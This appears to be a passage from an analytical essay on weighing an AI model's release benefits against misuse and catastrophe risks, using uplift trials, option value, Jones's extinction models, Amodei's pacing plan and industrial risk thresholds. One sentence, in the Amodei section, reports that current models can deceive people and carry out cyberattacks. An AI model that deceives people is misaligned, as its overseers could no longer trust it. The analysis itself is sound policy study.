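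Four people in the group with the models (5.2%) and five in the group without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The group with the models did somewhat better in four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that the models made success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore have been anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

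The trial is only weak evidence that the models make no difference. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for novices using those models. Security experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with the models would finish, about five times the actual share.

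Someone building a risk model could easily misuse the 1.42 by multiplying it across stages and concluding that a three-stage attack becomes 1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42, or 2.9, times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues estimated 1.32 for the three core tasks together. The AI models did not help equally with every task, and for one of the three, a smaller share of people succeeded with the models than without.

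The main question for newer models is whether they would remove the obstacles that the participants met. The 2025 models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and later models may make fewer such mistakes. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in skills that are hard to learn from text. The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

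Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models, so a developer has no good reason to treat 2.62 as the upper limit for a model released now. The trial's comparison group had only the internet. To measure the risk that a new model adds, researchers would have to give that group access to the models already on the market.

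Even where the trial's result applies, it leaves a wide range of possible harm. If people attempted ten biological attacks a year, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. A ratio of 1.42 would add 42 deaths, while the ends of the interval would give 26 fewer and 162 more. The numbers of attempts and deaths are invented for this example, and their real values are even less certain than the ratio because no trial can measure them.

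### A risk model of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried to estimate every link for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Most worked at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk, or at universities and security firms. They started with historical data on each kind of attack, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and had a security expert review each set of starting figures.

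Nine security experts then estimated how each link would change if attackers had an AI that could solve harder and harder hacking tasks. They gave a best guess, the highest and lowest values they found plausible, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. After discussing their reasons, they estimated again. A computer then repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them, producing a range for the total damage instead of a single figure.

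This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They found that AI available in 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the added damage were sometimes more than ten times as high as the AI model's. A few very high values pulled the average of the human estimates above the middle half of the results. Experts agreed much more closely on the chance that an attack would succeed than on how many attackers there would be or how much damage they would do. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

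Errors grow quickly when links are multiplied. If four links are each off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 16. Independent errors partly cancel, but the result could still easily be off by a factor of four. The starting point alone can also make a large difference. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the cyber damage that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add, using baselines of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion. Because it treats the additional attacks as a fraction of existing ones, the added damage should rise roughly in proportion to the baseline, or about tenfold across that range.

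Murray and colleagues also compare attackers who have AI with attackers who have none, and assume that safeguards do not hinder anyone. Their results therefore describe the effect of AI as a whole. A developer could estimate the harm a new model adds by running the method once for the best model already available and once for the new one, each with its own safeguards, and subtracting the first result from the second.

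### When every developer points to its rivals

Risk creep, the build-up of additions that each look small, can happen with only two releases. Suppose an attack has a yearly probability of 1.0%. If either of two developers releases a model with a certain ability, the probability rises to 2.0%. If both do, it rises only to 2.1%, because attackers need just one such model. Each developer assumes that the other will release its model, and so reports that its own release adds 0.1 percentage points. The two reported increases total 0.2 percentage points, although the releases together have raised the risk by 1.1 percentage points.

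Each developer is right that holding back prevents only 0.1 points if the other will release its model regardless. But neither can be sure the other will, so each should estimate the probability. If it is 60%, the expected addition from releasing is 60% of 0.1 plus 40% of 1.0, or 0.46 points. Even this may be too low if the developer's own release would prompt the rival to release too.

The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, can divide responsibility for the total risk, which the calculation above does not do. It averages what each developer adds over every order in which they could have acted. Here a developer adds 1.0 points if it goes first and 0.1 if it goes second, so its share is 0.55, and the two shares add up to the full 1.1. Regulators could use these shares to see who has contributed to the total risk, but a developer deciding about one release would still need the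 0.46.

The developer should measure benefit and harm against the same baseline, whichever it chooses. If a rival's model would give attackers nearly the same help, it would probably also give ordinary users nearly the same service. A developer that claims a share of the $172 billion as its benefit, but measures its harms against its closest competitor, is using a different baseline for each.

### Whether rough probabilities are worth using

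Many people doubt that anyone should base decisions on such uncertain numbers. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two long-standing supporters of new technology argue from their experience of environmental debates that claims about catastrophe can seem precise and empirical while resting on weak assumptions. They think people should therefore examine how a disaster would actually happen. They accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI, but distrust any single probability for the danger.

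The available data give the sceptics some support. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), no public source has complete figures on AI-enabled cyberattacks even against large financial firms, which are among the most closely watched targets. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also finds that current limitations make numerical thresholds for cyber risk hard to adopt. A company that wants to release a model could pick favourable values for a few unknown links in its estimate and present the result as scientific.

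Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reply that developers should put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and improve it as they learn more. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. When little is known, an honest estimate will have a wide range, and critics can see which assumptions they reject. Collman and colleagues believe building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, and they expect honest numbers to make the companies look reckless.

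Their argument holds even for someone who does not share that belief, because a developer that releases a model without an estimate still acts as if the risk were low enough. Suppose the release adds $860 million of benefit and the feared attack would do $1 trillion of damage. Measured in money alone, the release is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the attack by less than about one in 1,200. If estimates of that increase range from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the release passes this test even at the highest estimate. If they range from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the developer can't tell whether the release passes and needs better evidence or stronger safeguards.

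Comparisons between two versions of a release are often more reliable than estimates of the totals. If a safeguard stops four out of five attackers, it removes about four-fifths of the added harm, whether the total was ten deaths or 10,000. A developer can therefore learn which safeguards are worth adding before anyone agrees on how dangerous the model is. Whether the remaining harm is acceptable still depends on the disputed total.

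The sceptics' objection is a good reason to reject a single precise figure and to let people outside the company check the assumptions. An estimate is still worth making, because a decision based on a general impression relies on the same unknown links without showing them.

### Deaths and dollars

Adding saved hours and lost lives together requires a common unit. Governments often use money, and convert deaths into it with the value of a statistical life, the amount they are prepared to spend to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has used a value of about $13 million in recent years.

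Economists estimate this value from the small risks people accept. Suppose 10,000 workers each take a job that pays $1,300 a year more than a safer one and carries an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they receive an extra $13 million, and on average one more of them dies. The $13 million reflects how those workers trade money against a small risk, not what any of them would accept in exchange for certain death.

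At $13 million each, the 42 expected deaths in the biological example amount to about $550 million a year, less than the $860 million benefit in the consumer example. At the upper end of the trial's interval, 162 deaths amount to $2.1 billion, far more than the benefit. The harm could therefore be smaller or larger than the benefit on the same evidence, and a complete calculation would also include other harms and the effect of safeguards.

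Converting deaths into money does not avoid the ethical dispute over whether many small benefits can outweigh a death. If a death counts as $13 million, a gain of one dollar each for 14 million people outweighs it. Norcross could accept that result, but Scanlon and Voorhoeve would not.

The workers also chose their jobs and received the extra pay, whereas the victims of an attack would have done neither. The estimates rise with income, because richer people can pay more for safety. A developer that used a separate figure for each country would count a death in Malawi as a small fraction of one in Switzerland. Using one figure for every country avoids this, but someone still has to choose that figure.

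Valuing deaths in dollars works worst for the largest disasters. Eight billion deaths at $13 million each would come to hundreds of times what the world produces in a year, so the total doesn't describe a trade anyone could make. It also leaves out any permanent harm to survivors and later generations.

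## Allowing for harm that cannot be undone

A developer can usually fix a chatbot that gives bad advice about rashes, but it cannot undo an epidemic that its model helped cause. The developer can often wait for better evidence before deciding whether to release a model, an option that a simple comparison of benefit with harm leaves out. If the harm would be permanent, waiting may be the better choice even when the expected benefit of releasing immediately exceeds the expected harm.

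### The option value of waiting

Two papers from 1974 explain why. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land before anyone knows how much preserving it is worth. Development can't be undone, so waiting has an option value, which is the benefit of keeping the choice open until more is known. Claude Henry showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible projects too often. Both results hold even for people who don't mind risk.

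Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would earn 1 in each of two periods and has a 15% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and people can still use it in the second period, it causes a loss of 10 in that period.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 1 + 1 − 15% × 10 | 0.5 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, release only if safe | 85% × 1 | 0.85 |
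| Release now, learn the truth, withdraw in time if dangerous | 1 + 85% × 1 | 1.85 |

The irreversible release is worth 0.5, so a developer that asked only whether the benefits exceed the harms would go ahead. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit but is still worth more, because the developer never releases a dangerous model. If the developer can withdraw the model in time, releasing now is best, since it earns the first period's benefit without risking the loss.

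But the developer may not notice the danger in time. With a loss of 10, releasing now is better than waiting if the chance that the developer would withdraw a dangerous model in time is above 26%. With a loss of 100, that threshold rises to 93%. Monitoring that is reliable enough when the risk is fraud may therefore be far too unreliable when the risk is a pandemic. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them at all.

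### Facts that only a release reveals

The example assumes that the developer learns the truth by waiting. But some dangers appear only once people use a model, such as criminal uses that no tester thought of. Gans (2024) studied how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, and found that the best pace depends on how people learn about those harms. If they learn mainly from use, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption.

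In the example, suppose waiting teaches the developer nothing. After one period, releasing the model would still carry a 15% chance of losing 10, but would earn only 1. Releasing then is worth −0.5, so the developer would never release the model, and waiting is worth nothing. Releasing at once is better because it is worth 0.5. If tests during the wait have a probability *q* of showing whether the loss would occur, waiting is worth 0.85*q*, which is more than an immediate, irreversible release is worth only when *q* is above 59%.

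This objection is a better argument for small trials than for full releases. A developer that cannot withdraw a model gains little by discovering that it is dangerous. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, compares deploying at once, waiting, and running a pilot. A firm that waits can still deploy later but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own business. By running a pilot, it can learn this without fully committing. If a pilot with a tenth of the users earned 0.1 and settled the question, it would be worth 0.95 in the example, slightly more than waiting.

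A pilot also has limits, since testing a model with trusted researchers won't show a developer what criminals would do with it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that a staged decision has option value only if the downside is limited and there is a real choice to make later. A company that has already promised its investors a launch may no longer have that choice. If one pilot user could start an epidemic, keeping the pilot small does not limit the damage.

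### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the least likely outcomes can dominate a comparison of costs and benefits. Whether they do depends on how fast the probabilities fall as the losses grow. Suppose losses of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as larger losses are included. Statisticians call probabilities that fall this slowly a "fat tail". If the probabilities instead fell a hundredfold at each step, starting from the same 1 in 10, the expected loss would be only about 1.1.

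Weitzman's theorem combines a fat tail with the fact that a dollar matters more to people who have less. The tail is fat because people have seen few extreme events and cannot rule out that they are likelier than they seem. Under a common formula, halving someone's income makes each remaining dollar four times as valuable, and the value rises without limit as income approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that society should pay almost any price now to have slightly more in the worst possible future. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so the argument for a fat tail applies to AI at least as well as to the climate.

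William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result requires special conditions, including that the value of the last dollar rises without limit. Someone who valued money that way would pay any amount to avoid even a tiny chance of losing everything, and people do not behave that way. Robert Pindyck pointed out in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that society faces several possible catastrophes and cannot spend nearly everything on preventing each one. He also showed that if the value of the last dollar has a limit, a fat tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one.

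Weitzman accepted that some ceiling must exist, but argued that the answer then depends heavily on where an economist sets it. His theorem is a good reason to distrust any estimate of harm that leaves out the worst cases, but it does not settle whether a developer should release a model. If withholding AI could leave humanity defenceless against a natural pandemic, then withholding has a fat tail of harm, as releasing does.

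### Precaution, and the losses that delay causes

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might cause serious harm. He argued that it forbids everything, because refusing to act can also cause serious harm. But in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defended narrower versions. If a harm would be irreversible, regulators should be willing to pay something to keep their options open, as Arrow and Fisher's argument implies. If it would be catastrophic, they should take even a small probability seriously, count the social and economic effects that follow a disaster, and pay for a margin of safety, much as people buy insurance. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, Sunstein allows regulators to eliminate the worst case, provided this does not cost too much or create comparable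 dangers.

If testers suspect that a model could help someone start an epidemic, this principle may justify an extra month of tests, even if the delay costs users $290 million, as in the earlier consumer example. It gives much less support to withholding a model for ten years if the model would speed up the search for antibiotics, because patients would die in the meantime.

Those deaths are irreversible too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has supported slower development while recognising this harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Import AI (2026) quotes Bostrom's broader claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". His comparison with risky surgery depends on that claim. Caution can also prevent inventions without anyone knowing what was lost. Gans cites a study finding that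 patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of the manufacturers' legal liability.

Waiting can itself be risky. In climate policy, delaying emissions cuts lets carbon dioxide build up in the atmosphere, where it stays for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a simple model in which waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and dangerous tipping points are close. The studies the paper cites mostly favour acting early.

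A developer should therefore compare what each choice makes permanent. In the two-period example, the first period's benefit might be 1.5 instead of 1 because the model would save patients who will not live to the second period. The irreversible release would then be worth 1.0, which is more than waiting is worth. Large permanent losses from delay can thus outweigh the option value. Human extinction, however, would kill everyone a later release could have helped, in addition to the patients who would die during a year's delay.

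### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has calculated how high a risk of extinction might be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, starts with a model in which AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* each year but has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

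*v* < *g*/δ

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk, *g*/δ is 10 and AI is worth using at first. People should stop once they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ is only 5 and they should never start.

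How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance of extinction. Jones (2025) explains in slides that people need more years to enjoy what they have rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

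Rich and poor people would choose differently. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than 0.8%. A release that threatens extinction would expose both to the same risk.

Jones's other model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10% or consumption becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may fall by half. The highest risk worth accepting is

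δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth raises the limit very little, whereas halving the death rate raises it to more than a quarter. Longer lives don't lose their value as extra possessions do. If consumption made no difference to welfare, the limit would be

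1 − (*r* + new death rate) / (*r* + old death rate)

where *r* is the rate at which society discounts future welfare, after subtracting the birth rate. Jones sets *r* at 1%, so the limit from longer lives alone is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%.

Discounting can move the limit in either direction. Jones lowers *r* to −0.45%, which gives future people much more weight. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and no change in the death rate, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lives that extinction would prevent count for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too. Concern for future generations therefore favours caution only if AI would not lengthen lives much.

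Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and does not claim to know whether society should stop developing AI. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse has reason to accept less risk than the model allows.

As with Bostrom's formula, the limit is far lower for an ordinary release. Suppose a release permanently raised everyone's consumption by 0.01%, or about $4 a year for the average American. The rule in Jones's first model would then justify a one-time extinction risk of at most 1 in 60,000, which equals about 130,000 expected deaths.

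### Paying to reduce the risk

Both of these models take the danger as given. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. Jones recognises in *The A.I. Dilemma* that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk. The blog post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's model, and an August 2025 correction to the post reported that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

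Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. If that risk is spread over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

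His full model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios, even with no weight given to future generations. According to *Preventing the terminator scenario*, a newsletter's summary of the results, the best amount is 5.9% if the spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, more than the $172 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated Americans get from all the AI tools they use. Delaying one new model would cost far less, because people would keep the tools they have. But the delay counts as spending on safety only if it makes the model safer.

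### Adopting a technology gradually

Society can also adopt AI in some industries before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which many sectors can adopt a new technology while people learn whether it is dangerous. They found that adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

The formula in an online appendix by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) amounts to a rule for each sector, which should adopt the technology when

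gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the sector cannot switch back

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot return to the old technology afterwards.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI would earn an industry $1 billion a year, and that being unable to switch back after a disaster would cost $200 billion. If *μ* is 20%, *λ* is 10% and *η* is 50%, the expected loss is $2 billion a year and the industry should wait. If *μ* falls to 5%, the expected loss is $500 million a year and the industry should adopt AI. By Bayes' rule, *μ* would fall that far after about 16 years without a disaster, so research that could settle the question in two years would be very valuable. An industry that could always switch back would have no reason to wait.

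Faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, though the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* limits this result to cases where the damages are large. If damages grow with the technology's productivity, the yearly losses in an industry that cannot stop using it will rise. At a discount rate of 5%, a yearly loss that starts at $1 billion and grows by 2% a year has a present value of about $33 billion. If it grows by 4% a year, the present value is $100 billion.

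Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt the technology too soon. A uniform rule helps but is generally not enough, because the danger differs between sectors. By this reasoning, a developer might let people use a model for homework long before letting them run a power grid with it. Gans's objection also applies here, because years without a disaster are less reassuring if hardly anyone was using the technology.

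### Amodei's "extra year or two"

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, and compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers would learn far more now. In terms of the two-period example, he thinks *q* has risen.

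The claim holds only if waiting lowers the risk enough to justify the delay, and Jones's second model suggests how much is enough. With γ at 2, 10% growth, a halved death rate and a current extinction risk from AI of 10%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 9.5%, and a two-year delay if it lowers it to about 9.1%. Safety research could therefore justify a delay without eliminating the risk, though nobody knows how to measure a reduction that small.

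The slowdown must also last as long as Amodei hopes. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic promised in November 2026 to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the delays from such measures, and all fall well short of a year. A 14-day wait before each new model would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a legal requirement would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Postponing the training would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks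 this is a slight underestimate.

Companies must then use the time well and act on what they learn. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants more work on alignment, testing, and understanding what happens inside models. Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This suggests it did not waste the time, but is little evidence of whether its models are better aligned. The company has also said it will extend the delay if its safety work is not good enough by January 2027. If it keeps that promise, the delay will be a real option, because the company will still be able to choose whether to extend it.

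Rivals are the hardest problem for any delay. If a less careful developer reaches the same capability on the original date, a careful developer's delay makes patients wait longer for its model but postpones little of the danger. Amodei wants companies and governments to coordinate, but considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion piece, objects that he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. It adds that nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a more powerful successor or answering users' questions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement.

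## Setting the limit, and deciding who sets it

Even after a delay and with good safeguards, some risk remains, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Regulators of aircraft, power stations and chemical plants usually do this in advance, by setting a risk threshold that every design must meet. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung found that regulators had mostly set their thresholds by looking at the risks people already accept, copying the limits of another industry, or comparing costs with benefits.

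### Risks people already accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr assumed that society learns by trial and error how many accidental deaths to accept for the benefits of a technology. If so, accident records show how much risk people consider acceptable. Starr compared deaths with benefits for activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, and he compared accident rates with wages in mining. He found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, and that people accepted about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones.

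If a technology did twice as much good, the cube rule would allow it to be eight times as dangerous, while comparing expected benefit with expected harm would allow only twice the danger.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis on the same data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities the power was about six, so doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about 64. But the involuntary curve rested on only three points, after Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two curves crossed, so the data did not support a constant thousandfold gap between them.

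The mining result depended on what counts as a benefit. A mine has to pay its workers something even for safe work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour to account for this, the accident rate rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay, not to its cube. They also noted that Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave $100. Under a cube rule, that tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk a thousandfold.

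Even a reliable pattern would show only what people put up with. Someone who drives to work on a dangerous road may have no train to take, and may not know how dangerous the road is. The method suits AI even less, because much of the risk falls on people who have not accepted it in any sense.

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's approach by asking people directly. Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, considered 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some rated each one's benefit to society, and the others rated its risk of death. Everyone then said whether each activity's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be or how many times riskier it could be.

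The answers contradicted Starr's starting assumption. In half of their judgements, people said the present risk was too high, and perceived risk had little relation to perceived benefit. People said they would accept more risk from more beneficial activities, but the correlation was weak, at 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. Differences in benefit therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk.

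Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016, *What makes risk acceptable?*) repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans and found no significant link. Participants now judged two-thirds of the risks acceptable and a quarter too high. They rated the benefit of vaccinations nearly three times as high as that of handguns, yet their answers implied they would accept more than five times as much risk from handguns. Both samples were small, but a regulator who based a limit on such answers would struggle to defend it.

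In both surveys, perceived danger depended largely on dread and unfamiliarity. People dread hazards that could kill many at once, and hazards feel unfamiliar when they are new or poorly understood. Loss of control of an AI system would probably score high on both, so people may demand more safety from AI than from a familiar technology that kills as many people.

*Risk within Reason* (1990) criticises this kind of reaction. It argues that society often gives too much weight to vivid but unlikely dangers and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and does too little to reduce the risks of driving and diet. The criticism is persuasive when good statistics show that a feared hazard is small, but no such statistics exist for an AI catastrophe. The number of people such a catastrophe could kill at once is also a sensible reason for extra caution.

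### Limits in other industries

Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from another industry or country. A developer that wanted to do the same would have to choose among limits that cover different events and use different units.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
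| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK major industrial sites | One accident that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Dutch nuclear power | One accident that kills 10 × *N* people | 10⁻⁵/*N*² a year |

The criterion for 50 deaths comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

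The aviation limit is per flight hour and the upper limit for British nuclear power is per year, so the 100,000-fold gap between the two figures exaggerates how much stricter the aviation limit is. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year at the aviation limit has a three-in-a-million yearly chance of a failure that could kill everyone on board, which makes the limit about 33 times stricter than the nuclear one. The comparison is still inexact, because the nuclear limit is for the death of a single person.

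A limit for AI would also need a unit. If the limit applied to each model, total risk could still rise as more models were released. A year may also be too short a period to measure risk over, since a group that used a model to develop a biological weapon might need several years.

The limit also depends on how many kinds of accident it covers. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total almost unchanged. Similarly, a limit that covered only biological attacks should be lower than one that also covered cyberattacks and loss of control.

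### Stricter limits for larger accidents

Many regulators limit both the risk to each individual and the societal risk, which is the yearly likelihood that one event kills many people. The Dutch limit on societal risk falls with the square of the number of deaths. It is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, and 10,000 times lower for one that kills 1,000.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit per year | Expected deaths at that limit | Limit if the rule divided by *N* |
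|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | One per 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | One per 100,000 years | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | One per million years | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 trillion | One per 100 million years | 1 in a billion |

The Dutch rule reflects an aversion to large accidents. It divides by *N*², so an accident ten times as large must be a hundred times as rare, and the expected deaths fall by a factor of ten. A regulator that cared only about the expected number of deaths would divide by *N*, making the larger accident ten times as rare and leaving the expected deaths unchanged. The Dutch rule therefore counts 1,000 deaths in one accident as worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents.

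This aversion is reasonable, because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole town, which the same number of deaths in scattered accidents would not do. But a steep slope can also lead to more deaths. Suppose one plant has a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing ten people, and another has a one-in-100-million chance of killing 1,000. The Dutch rule allows the first plant and forbids the second, although the first would kill ten times as many people on average.

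The rule sets limits for severe AI harms that nobody could check. An attack that killed 100,000 people would need an annual probability below one in 10 trillion, but estimates of such risks can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Reactor risks are easier to estimate because engineers can study a reactor part by part and draw on decades of operating records.

Regulators also disagree about how strict to be. Many cap an individual's risk of death at one in a million a year. But according to a review that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A developer that may choose which industry to copy can therefore pick from limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

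A limit copied from another product also reflects a judgement about that product's benefits. When American nuclear regulators set their safety goals, they compared nuclear power with coal, its competitor for generating electricity. Frontier AI has no obvious alternative to compare it with in this way.

### Working out a limit from costs and benefits

Few regulators have set their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits, but shipping regulators are an exception. They used company revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation produces for each death, then applied that ratio to ships.

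Suppose airlines earn $500 billion a year and 500 people die in crashes (both figures are invented). That is $1 billion of revenue per death. If the same ratio set the limit elsewhere, a shipping industry that earned $20 billion could cause no more than 20 deaths, and an AI release worth $860 million, as in the earlier consumer example, could cause less than one expected death. Valuing each death at $13 million would instead allow 66. The aviation ratio is much stricter because it reflects the level of risk a very safe industry has achieved, which may be far below the maximum people would tolerate.

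Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI is worth. Many people use chatbots without paying, and a scientific discovery made with AI may help millions while earning the developer almost nothing. Koessler and colleagues still think AI may need a limit based on costs and benefits, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits.

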